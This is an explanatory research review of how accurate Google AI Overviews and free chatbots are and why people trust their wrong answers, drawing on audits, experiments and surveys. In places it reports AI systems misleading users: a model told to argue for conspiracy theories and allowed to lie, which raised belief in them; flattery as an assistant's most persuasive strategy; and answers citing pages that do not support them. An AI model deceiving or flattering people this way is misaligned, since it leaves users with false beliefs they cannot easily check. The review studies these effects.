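Google's AI Overviews reach more than two billion people, who get them free and without asking. Google builds them from web pages and its own database of facts, using a version of Gemini, and says this makes them less likely to hallucinate than other AI products. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) are audits that compared statements in AI Overviews with the pages they cite.

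| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time of test | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Searches | 55,393 trending searches on 19 topics | 3,611 health questions |
| Searches that produced an Overview | 14%, or 65% of those phrased as questions | 96% |
| Cited sources compared with ordinary results | More credible than the first page | Worse than the top five on four of six criteria |
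| Statements the cited pages didn't support | 11% | About 43% of statements with a citation |

The two audits measured source quality differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score for each website as a whole, while Agnoli and colleagues checked individual pages for features such as a qualified author, dates and references. A reputable website can still publish pages without these features. Neither measure establishes whether a page is correct.

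Both audits found that the sources Overviews cite differ from the top search results. Nearly 30 percent of the websites cited in Xu and colleagues' sample didn't appear on the first page of results. In the health audit, Overviews cited only 44 percent of the top five results and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline than ordinary search did. Google's strict ranking standards for health information evidently don't fully determine what an Overview cites.

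The gap between 11 and 43 percent may also come from differences in the questions and methods. Trending searches are mostly short, while the health questions averaged 44 words and came from HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations with chatbots. Xu and colleagues also divided answers into smaller claims. Agnoli and colleagues judged support with a classifier that agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. When it disagreed, it was usually too strict, and they corrected the 43 percent estimate for this. In one of their examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

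A further 21 percent of all statements in the health Overviews were factual claims without a citation. Of the Overviews for high-risk questions, 18 percent had no citations at all, compared with 6 percent for low-risk questions, so users more often had no cited sources to check when a mistake could do more harm.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the Overviews against criteria written by doctors. The Overviews earned 54 percent of the points for accuracy and 22 percent of those for completeness. For some questions, the doctors had listed an inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22 percent of the Overviews for those questions contained such a claim. Overviews whose statements matched their citations were no more accurate than the others. This can happen because a model can state a true fact from memory and attach a poor link, or accurately repeat a page that is wrong.

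Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with how well they supported the claims. Better sources would therefore reduce errors that come from the sources, but they wouldn't fix misreadings or bad links.

### How common each fault is

The table gives the closest available measurements for each fault. They can't be added or ranked, because some are shares of answers and others are shares of statements, and the questions were very different.

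| Fault | Measurement | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad source | Shopping answers that recommended a risky site (Podqi) | About 5% of answers |
| Bad source | Answers that used a Pravda link to support a false claim (Alyukov and colleagues) | 1% of answers |
| Good source misread | Claims in AI Overviews that conflicted with the cited page (Xu and colleagues) | 4% of claims |
| Link that doesn't support the sentence | Claims in AI Overviews that the cited page didn't address (Xu and colleagues) | 7% of claims |
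| Link that doesn't support the sentence | Statements in health Overviews that no cited page supported (Agnoli and colleagues) | About 43% of cited statements |

The 4 percent only roughly measures misreading. Some of the cited pages may not have been good sources, and a claim that conflicts with a page may have come from another page or from the model's memory. The 7 percent may be too high, because the software that collected the pages could have missed some of their text. In the health audit, the 43 percent may include misread pages as well as irrelevant ones.

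### Do small models handle sources worse?

None of these studies shows whether small models choose worse pages than large ones, because Podqi, NewsGuard and NPR compared products, which differ in their search systems and instructions as well as their models. If a company's free and paid chatbots use the same search index, both will find the same fake store, but the larger model may be more likely to reject it.

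Thoresen and Smart found that model size had no consistent effect on reading performance above 12 billion parameters, but their benchmark did not require models to choose between a good page and a bad one.

*Model comparison appendix for "LLMs grooming or data voids?"* (Alyukov et al., 2025) compares 52 answers from ChatGPT-4o with 52 from the smaller 4o-mini. ChatGPT-4o supported a false claim in three answers (6 percent) and 4o-mini in none, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also can't show whether 4o-mini found better pages, interpreted them more accurately or rejected the claims based on its training. The result doesn't support the idea that smaller models are more likely to accept false claims, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

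More reasoning may not help much with bad sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that reasoning raised models' fact-checking scores by only 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Web search helped more, though inconsistently, and evidence selected by the researchers also helped. For fact-checking, the pages a free chatbot retrieves may therefore matter more than how much it reasons. To test whether model size also matters, researchers could give a small and a large model the same mixture of reliable and unreliable pages, then record which pages each one uses and what it takes from them.

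## Experiments on why people believe fluent wrong answers

To find out why people believe false answers, researchers randomly split participants into groups and show each group a different version of the same answer, such as a fluent one or a curt one. Any clear difference in belief between the groups then comes from the version rather than from the kind of person reading it.

Experiments differ in what they measure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares earlier studies, distinguishes between skepticism (doubting an answer), verification (checking it) and reliance (using it). These don't always go together. For example, someone may doubt the date a chatbot gives for a footbridge but still use it in a school essay because checking it is too much trouble.

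### Fluent and wrong, or curt and right

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested four versions of a chat about *The Lord of the Rings* on readers who had all passed a quiz on the subject. The chatbot was either fluent or curt, and its answers either contained hallucinations or didn't. Most readers missed the errors. They rated the fluent chatbot with errors as highly as the curt one without errors, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

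Errors may still have lowered the ratings. If errors lowered a chatbot's rating by half a point and fluency raised it by half a point, the fluent, wrong version would tie with the curt, correct one. The tie means that fluency made up for any penalty for errors, which may have been small because most readers missed the errors.

Psychologists have long thought that fluency persuades because people treat the ease with which they take in a statement as a sign that it is true. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls this habit the fluency heuristic. It often works with human speakers, because someone who knows a subject well can usually explain it clearly, but it works badly with language models, whose answers are just as fluent when they are guesses.

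The quiz makes the Radboud result more worrying, because it suggests that knowing a subject isn't enough to catch errors in it. A reader also has to compare each sentence with what they know, and text that is easy to read gives them little reason to. But the quiz couldn't cover everything, so some readers may not have known the facts that the chatbot got wrong.

A conversational tone can also make false statements more credible. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly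 conversational, but doesn't say how much more. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a chatty tone makes people worse at telling true from false or just more trusting of everything.

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, had already found a similar effect. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help and found that they were less likely to believe its hallucinations when it was polite. Users may find it easier to disagree with a polite chatbot than with a chatty one, so "tone" is probably too broad a category.

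### Length and confident wording

Researchers can measure a language model's internal confidence by the probability it assigns to an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared this with the confidence of people who read the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Participants were asked how likely each answer was to be right.

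People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between readers' confidence in the answers and the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 60 percent confident in a set of answers, and 60 percent of them are right. If readers expect 80 percent to be right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

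They also found a discrimination gap, meaning the model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers did. That confidence could therefore have warned readers about some of the wrong answers, but the wording of the explanations didn't convey it.

Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Readers may take length as a sign of effort or knowledge. That can be reasonable when a person wrote the explanation, since writing more takes work, but a language model can add a paragraph in a few seconds.

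Confident wording can also affect how people judge themselves. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a system that expressed high confidence stayed more confident after they stopped working with it. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

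*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested eight styles of advice on 40 claims, which participants judged before and after reading the advice. Average accuracy rose to 72 percent. Confidence rose with all eight styles, but accuracy improved significantly with only five.

### Links that nobody needs to open

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that links make people trust answers they haven't checked. In a randomized experiment with a nationally representative US sample, people trusted AI search less than ordinary search on average. Adding links and citations raised their trust in AI search, even when the links were wrong or invented.

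Many readers apparently take a link as a sign that someone has already checked the claim. This matters most for chatbots that search the web. On HalluHard, most of the errors that models still made with search were claims that cited real pages which didn't support them. A reader who only glances at the links would find such answers reassuring.

Clicking is not a reliable sign of checking, either. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more often but spent less time evaluating the results. Some of them may have clicked to read more about an answer they had already accepted.

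### Readers who can't check and readers who don't

Some people believe a wrong answer, such as bad medical advice, because they lack the knowledge to question it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones.

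Participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the accurate AI answers highest, but they found the inaccurate ones about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they would be likely to follow the inaccurate advice. They might be more careful with a real illness of their own, but they would have no more medical knowledge for judging the advice.

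Others have all the information they need and still accept a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave tested this with an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

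In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave let people consult an AI assistant and secretly varied its accuracy. Good advice raised people's scores, and bad advice lowered them below the scores of people with no assistant, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgment.

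Participants could have caught many of these errors with a minute of arithmetic, so lack of knowledge explains less here than it does for medical advice. Knowing more about medicine would help people with the inaccurate health answers, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't stop to add up the prices of the bat and ball.

Checking the source seems to partly protect people from wrong AI answers. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) tested people on what they had seen in videos, with help from either a useful AI or a deceiving one. The deceiving AI lowered accuracy more than any other factor in the analysis. The loss was much smaller among people who engaged properly with the video, at 9.4 percent for short videos and 5.1 percent for long ones. But these people chose to engage, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

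### When people ignore good advice

People can also go wrong by failing to use a correct answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would use.

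| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than those who used their normal methods. Some left important symptoms out of their messages. In other conversations the model named a relevant condition, but the participant didn't include it in the final answer. Models often suggested several conditions, and participants had no good way to choose among them.

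Fluency can't fully explain this result, because it should also have made people more likely to accept the model's good suggestions. The result also shows that benchmark scores are limited evidence of how much a free chatbot helps its users. A model that scores 95 percent on complete case descriptions may help much less when a worried person describes only half the symptoms.

### Giving up "I don't know"

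Language models tend to guess instead of abstaining, and their advice seems to make people more likely to do the same. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

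The researchers chose film details that few people write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. The results show what people do when the available advice is bad and they have no sign that it is. They don't show how often chatbots are wrong about films, because stronger models, including GPT-5.5, got many of the questions right.

In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for those who could ask the AI. A repeat with 310 people used prepared wrong answers, and the rates were 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it. The next two experiments, with 812 and 843 people, also recorded how often people were right. Some participants in these two gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

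| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI → with AI | Right without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |

People with AI answered nearly everything and were right much less often. This is overreliance.

Study 2 also asked people how confident they were. Without AI or money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 and 28 percent of answers were right, so as a group people were almost perfectly calibrated about films they half remembered. With AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10 percent, so the advice distorted people's sense of what they knew more than it worsened their answers.

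The participants were arguably being reasonable, not careless, when they trusted the AI, since chatbots are right about most things and nobody had told them that this one was bad at film details. But that doesn't make the problem smaller, because users of real chatbots don't know in advance which subjects a model is bad at either.

In Study 4, with 853 people, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, much as Google's AI Overviews do. When no money was at stake, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35 percent to 1 percent. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to consult an AI, a choice that people who already trusted it might have been more likely to make.

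### Arguing with a chatbot

Challenging the chatbot may not help much when a reader doubts an answer. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

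Costello and colleagues found that the model could substantially raise belief in the conspiracy as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. But large changes in belief were more common when it argued against the conspiracy. Arguing against the conspiracy also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterward, while arguing for it had little effect on the posts.

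These were deliberate lies, which an ordinary chatbot rarely tells. But a reader faced with a well-argued false statement has to judge it without knowing whether it is a lie or a mistake. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less able to promote a conspiracy.

People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many said that an AI's position is fixed, so they presumably saw little point in arguing. These experiments were about opinions, and people may defend a fact they are sure of more firmly.

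### Do people learn which chatbot to trust?

Most experiments give people one short session with an unfamiliar chatbot, but regular users might learn from experience how reliable theirs is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each.

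In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it could argue for either answer, and Jones and colleagues measured whether people followed it. The first experiment had 123 students after exclusions, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second was the same but without this feedback.

| Followed the assistant | It had always been right | It had always been wrong |
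|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned quickly. Without it, they were at least as likely to follow the assistant that had always been wrong as the one that had always been right. The second row shows that people learned nothing about the assistant from four conversations full of false arguments. The ten-point difference there isn't evidence that people prefer bad advice, since Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive.

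Learning that a source is reliable also makes its occasional errors harder to resist, which matters for chatbots because they are right most of the time. In the first experiment, 24 people had an assistant that was right four times and then argued for a false answer. Their confidence shifted strongly toward that answer.

Participants' trust was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, they followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time. Flattery was the strategy most often associated with success. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were the most resistant.

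Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find difficult. In a trial run, 90 students got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing. People would probably notice more mistakes about their own town or job, but they also have less need to ask a chatbot about those subjects. They get no feedback on many of the questions they do ask. Someone who asks when a distant footbridge opened may never find out that the answer was wrong.

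### Warnings and stated uncertainty

A remedy for overreliance has to make people doubt false answers more than true ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a user believes them all. If a warning makes the user reject a fifth of the answers at random, the user avoids 2 wrong answers but loses 18 right ones. One in ten of the answers the user still believes is wrong, the same as before. A more precise signal might lead the user to reject 5 wrong answers and 5 right ones. About 6 percent of the answers the user still believes would then be wrong.

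General warnings have had mixed results. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, with or without a disclaimer that the chatbot's training data was uncertain. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or believed the information.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) found a better result. In its experiment, 419 people rated genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations, and a warning helped them notice the hallucinations without significantly lowering their ratings of the genuine answers. But they were asked to judge each text's accuracy, so the warning told them what to look for. Someone who just wants to know about sunscreen isn't looking for errors and can easily overlook a disclaimer.

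When asked how they had identified hallucinations, 71 percent of these participants mentioned claims they couldn't verify, 58 percent logical errors and 58 percent a lack of common sense. A believable wrong date contains no logical error and fits with common sense, so the last two signs are least useful for the small factual mistakes that better models still make.

Telling readers how uncertain each answer is seems more promising than a general warning, because it lowers trust mainly where trust is undeserved. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the models' explanations to sound less certain when the model's internal confidence was lower. Readers' confidence moved closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

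Matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence works only as well as that confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. If a chatbot has found a false date on a hotel's website, it may be highly confident in the date because the website states it plainly. Confident wording would then make the website's error more convincing.

Li and Aral tested another way of showing uncertainty, which was to highlight how certain the AI was of its statements. People trusted the statements less and were less willing to share them, whether the certainty was high or low. Perhaps any highlighting reminds people that an AI can be wrong, and they react to the reminder more than to the level of certainty shown. If so, they would reject correct answers along with false ones.

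The two results may differ because people readily understand "I'm not sure", while a highlighted passage needs explaining. The experiments also used different measures. One measured how likely people thought an answer was to be right, and the other measured trust and willingness to share. A company that wanted to use either method would need to test it on right and wrong answers together.

### Buttons, money and feedback

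Liao and Sundar also tested ways to prompt people to check answers. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and some had to click it before they could continue. A fourth group got none of these. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and that nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

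People who choose to check may be more skeptical to begin with, so the optional button probably looks more effective than it is. The required button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click it. But all the answers in this experiment were false. A button on a real chatbot would mostly confirm correct answers, and after many confirmations people might click without reading the result. A real checking tool would also make mistakes.

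Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful in the film experiments. In Study 3, people with money at stake asked the AI about an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people without, and their accuracy was 16 percent rather than 11 percent. In Study 4, where the AI's advice appeared automatically, accuracy was 14 percent with money at stake and 7 percent without. People with AI still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

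Participants declined too few questions even for their own financial interest. If the shares in the table count all six questions, those in Study 2 with money at stake lost about 8 cents on average without AI and about 38 cents with it. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. They knew about the penalty but still guessed, as did the language models that scored below zero when wrong answers were penalized.

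Marcoccia and colleagues had to use bad advice to measure this, so refusing to follow it always looked wise. With a chatbot that is usually right, the same caution would sometimes lower accuracy. Shaw and Nave's participants did better with good advice than without any, so they would have got fewer answers right if they had generally distrusted advice. A few cents also give people much less reason to check an answer than a real decision does, such as whether chest pain needs an ambulance. But someone making that decision also has less time and may be less calm.

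Feedback had the clearest effect, since it reduced reliance on a bad assistant but not on a good one. It is also the hardest remedy to provide, because a company that could tell users the correct answer after every question would already have given it to them. Later corrections are more practical, and Costello and colleagues found that they reversed the effect of the false conspiracy arguments. But a company would first have to discover which of its past answers were wrong.

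### Free and paid chatbots

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to the free or paid version of the same chatbot. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) compares the quality of answers from free and paid tiers, but it doesn't test how readers respond to them. Nobody has shown that a free chatbot's errors are more or less convincing than a paid one's.

The Radboud experiment gives some reason to expect that people accept about the same share of false answers from free and paid versions. Small models now write about as smoothly as large ones, and most readers in the experiment missed errors even on a subject they knew. If the share is the same, the number of false beliefs will be proportional to the error rates. Based on OpenAI's August figures for Luna and Sol, free users would then come away with about 1.75 times as many false beliefs as paid users from the same fact-heavy questions.

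Answer length could widen that gap. GPT-6 Luna's medical answers are longer than GPT-6 Sol's, and work by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that readers trust longer answers more, whether or not they are more accurate.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving people Luna's and Sol's answers to the same questions, some in their original wording and some edited to the same length and tone. If Luna misled more people than Sol only in the original wording, the cause would be its style. If it still misled more people after the editing, the cause would be its errors. The experiment should also run for weeks and let people ask their own questions, because five conversations in a laboratory can't show what people learn from a chatbot they use every day.

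## Surveys and browsing records: who checks an answer

People rarely open the sources of an AI answer in everyday use, though many say they do. Browsing records and chat logs show what people did but not why. Researchers can use surveys to find out why, but the answers depend on respondents' memory and honesty.

### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, all of whom had agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18 percent of these produced an AI Overview. The table shows what people did next, with the remainder in the last row.

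| Next step, share of visits | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Went to another Google search or a different site | about 65% | about 69% |

People might click less on pages with a summary simply because of what they searched for. Google produced summaries for 60 percent of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "when", and a short text can often answer those. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the same month of data to test this. People still clicked less on pages with a summary after the researchers allowed for the length and form of the search and for differences between people. Because they didn't run an experiment, they don't claim that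 the summaries caused the difference.

Summaries also seem to make less difference after questions, which are the searches most like a chatbot prompt. In their model, the odds of ending the session after a simple keyword search were about 60 percent higher if there was a summary. After a question, they were only about 20 to 30 percent higher, partly because people often stop after a question anyway.

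The 1 percent figure may be somewhat too low. The researchers could match clicks only to the first three links in each summary, and they collected the summaries in April, by which time some had probably changed. On a phone, Google may also hide the sources until the user taps "Show more". The records are more than a year and a half old, and people may have changed their habits since.

### Why an unopened link is weak evidence of misplaced trust

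Even on search pages without a summary, 85 percent of visits led to no click on a result. The typical summary was 67 words long, so someone who wants to know when a footbridge opened can read the year and leave. Another reader may doubt the year but not care enough to check. A third may type in the address of the town council's website, which Pew would count as leaving for a different site if the address wasn't among the results.

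Trust is misplaced only if the answer is wrong and the reader believes it. Suppose people see 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain a false claim, and open a cited link in 1 percent of cases, whether or not the summary is right. They would read about 990 summaries without opening a link, but about 940 of those would be correct. Readers would therefore be wrongly trusting at most 5 percent of the 990, and fewer if some noticed the errors themselves.

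The low rate of link use is better evidence about how well links help catch errors than about the readers. In this example, people open a link in a false summary at most once. Links can't help readers catch many errors if so few people open them, and in Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust even when the links were wrong.

### What people ask and how often they push back

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14 percent in July 2024 to 24 percent a year later. This category covers facts that should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so roughly 600 million a day were seeking information.

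Factual errors matter in other categories too. Tutoring and teaching, which Chatterji and colleagues count as practical guidance along with health advice, made up 10 percent of messages. In many messages, though, users ask ChatGPT to edit or translate their own text, which gives it fewer chances to make factual errors.

The sample leaves out people who use ChatGPT without logging in, who can't be on a paid plan, so the study misses part of the free audience. The sample also leaves out people who gave their age as under 18 and those who refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that asking for information or advice was still the largest category outside work. That analysis combines Free, Go, Plus and Pro users.

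Chatterji and colleagues also looked for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. By July 2025, satisfied replies were more than four times as common as dissatisfied ones. This ratio is a poor guide to accuracy, because someone who believes a false date may well thank the chatbot for it. It also doesn't show how often users ask for evidence.

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used a Claude model to look for signs of careful use in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7 percent of the conversations, questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8 percent and pointed out possible missing context in 20.3 percent.

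Users checked facts in 5.5 percent of conversations in which Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or an app, compared with 9.2 percent of other conversations. This may be the fluency effect from the experiments occurring in real use, prompted by a polished product rather than a polished sentence. But designing an app involves fewer facts than answering a legal question, and Anthropic points out that users may have tested the product outside the chat.

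Users who didn't check facts in the conversation were not always careless, since some conversations contained nothing worth checking, and some users compared the answer with what they already knew or looked it up in another window. Still, the figures may be too high for chatbot users in general, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges and thinks its users lean toward early adopters. Someone who asks one question and leaves can't object in the chat, and many people who just want a fact probably do that. The report doesn't compare free users with subscribers.

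### What people say about trust and checking

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* is based on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States. Among those who had seen AI answers in search results, 50 percent said they trusted the answers. A third said they always or often clicked the links, 37 percent said sometimes, and 28 percent said rarely or never.

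A year later, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) looked at people who get news from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. About 42 percent said they always or often clicked through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists. The share ranged from 26 percent in Denmark to 56 percent in South Korea.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives a much lower figure from the same research. It reports that 44 percent of active users trust AI-generated news, but that "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". The 4 percent is almost certainly a share of everyone surveyed, although it is easy to read as a share of chatbot users, like the 44 percent. Only 10 percent of all respondents used chatbots for news each week, and 42 percent of that is about 4 percent.

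In 2026, 20 percent of people across all the countries, and 6 percent in Britain, said they trusted chatbot answers. This doesn't contradict the 44 percent, which covers only people who use chatbots for news. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who distrust them may avoid them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, offers some support for the second explanation, since most people who didn't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as a reason. Distrust then keeps some people from using chatbots at all, and those who do use them are the least inclined to check the answers.

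About three in ten US adults in that survey said chatbots helped keep them informed, and 5 percent said chatbots made them less informed, a figure that can't include people who are misinformed and don't know it.

The next table sets what people say next to what they do.

| Behavior | Source | Measured how | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or often click links in AI search answers | Reuters Institute, 2025 | Survey | 33% of people who had seen such answers |
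| Always or often click through from chatbot news | Press Gazette, on the 2026 survey | Survey | 42% of people who use chatbots for news |
| Click a link in an AI summary | Pew Research Center, 2025 | Browsing records | 1% of visits |
| Check facts during a chat | Anthropic, 2026 | Chat logs | 8.7% of longer conversations |

The surveys count people and the browsing records count visits, so 33 percent and 1 percent could both be right, but only if respondents used the word "often" oddly. If a third of people opened a link in one summary out of five, everyone else never did, and all of them saw the same number of summaries, people would open a link in nearly 7 percent of visits, several times the rate Pew recorded.

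Some of the gap may come from how people understood the question. Some may have remembered an ordinary result they clicked below the summary as a link in the AI answer. Pew recorded such clicks in 8 percent of visits. The survey also covered five countries besides the United States. But some people probably overstate how much they check, since checking sounds responsible. The Reuters Institute warns that what people report may differ from what they do.

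Many people in the 2025 survey also said they checked answers about health or politics more than answers on other topics. This would be a sensible habit, and a low average could hide it. Someone who looks up fifty trivial things and one drug dose, and checks only the dose, has checked the answer that most needed it but only about 2 percent of the total. Pew's click rates combine all topics, so they can't show whether people really check some topics more than others.

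### Do free users know which model answers them?

Free users might check more answers, or press the Think button more often, if they knew that subscribers get a larger model. Matthias Bastian argued in The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, in August 2026, that many people don't know this because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". He sees a real difference in quality between the plans and says free users can no longer use OpenAI's most capable reasoning models.

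After the article came out, OpenAI objected that GPT-5.6 Luna was better than the previous free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and that it was "not accurate" to describe free users as restricted to a weaker experience. Bastian changed the text to make Luna's improvement clearer, but kept the main argument.

OpenAI compared the free plan with its earlier version, while Bastian compared it with the paid plan. Judging by OpenAI's August tests, both are right about the models, because Luna did better than GPT-5.5 Instant but mostly worse than Sol.

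Bastian cites no survey on whether many users fail to realize this. The article says that users largely ignored the menu for switching models, but they may have known what it did. The Pew survey asked which brands people used, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, so its answers can't show whether people know that one brand has different models.

There are good reasons to think many free users don't know which model they have. OpenAI's own help pages were out of date, Full Fact's reporters couldn't tell which version an app was running, and ChatGPT's voice mode apparently gave Husk the wrong model name. Researchers could test Bastian's claim by surveying free users about which model they have and whether subscribers get the same one, then comparing the answers with their accounts.

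### Who uses free chatbots

Chatbot use rises with income in the United States. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41 percent of lower-income adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 49 percent of middle-income and 66 percent of upper-income adults. These figures combine free and paid use.

Free users aren't necessarily mostly poor, even though lower-income users seem more likely to be on a free plan. If 90 percent of lower-income users and 75 percent of upper-income users had free plans, about 37 percent of all lower-income adults would be using a free chatbot, compared with 50 percent of all upper-income adults.

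Age makes a larger difference than income. The figures for AI search summaries come from the same survey, as published by Pew Research Center.

| Age | Use chatbots | Read AI search summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 38% |

Many people over 50 who never use a chatbot still read AI answers, because search engines show them automatically. Ten percent of all adults weren't sure whether they had read such summaries, so some people may never consider whether to trust an AI answer.

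ChatGPT is spreading among older people and in lower-income countries. In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, 18-to-25-year-olds sent about 46 percent of the messages from users who gave their age. OpenAI reports that by mid-2026 the share from people over 35 was rising in nearly every country, and that in France and Czechia it had grown by more than ten percentage points in a year. By 2025, use had grown faster in low- and middle-income countries. In the second quarter of 2026, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person. A monthly subscription costs more relative to income in many of these countries, so free plans may be especially common there, but OpenAI's country figures don't separate free from paid personal plans.

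OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated in October, compares plans only on how likely a message is to be about work. Comparing plans by country and age would show who depends on the free version.

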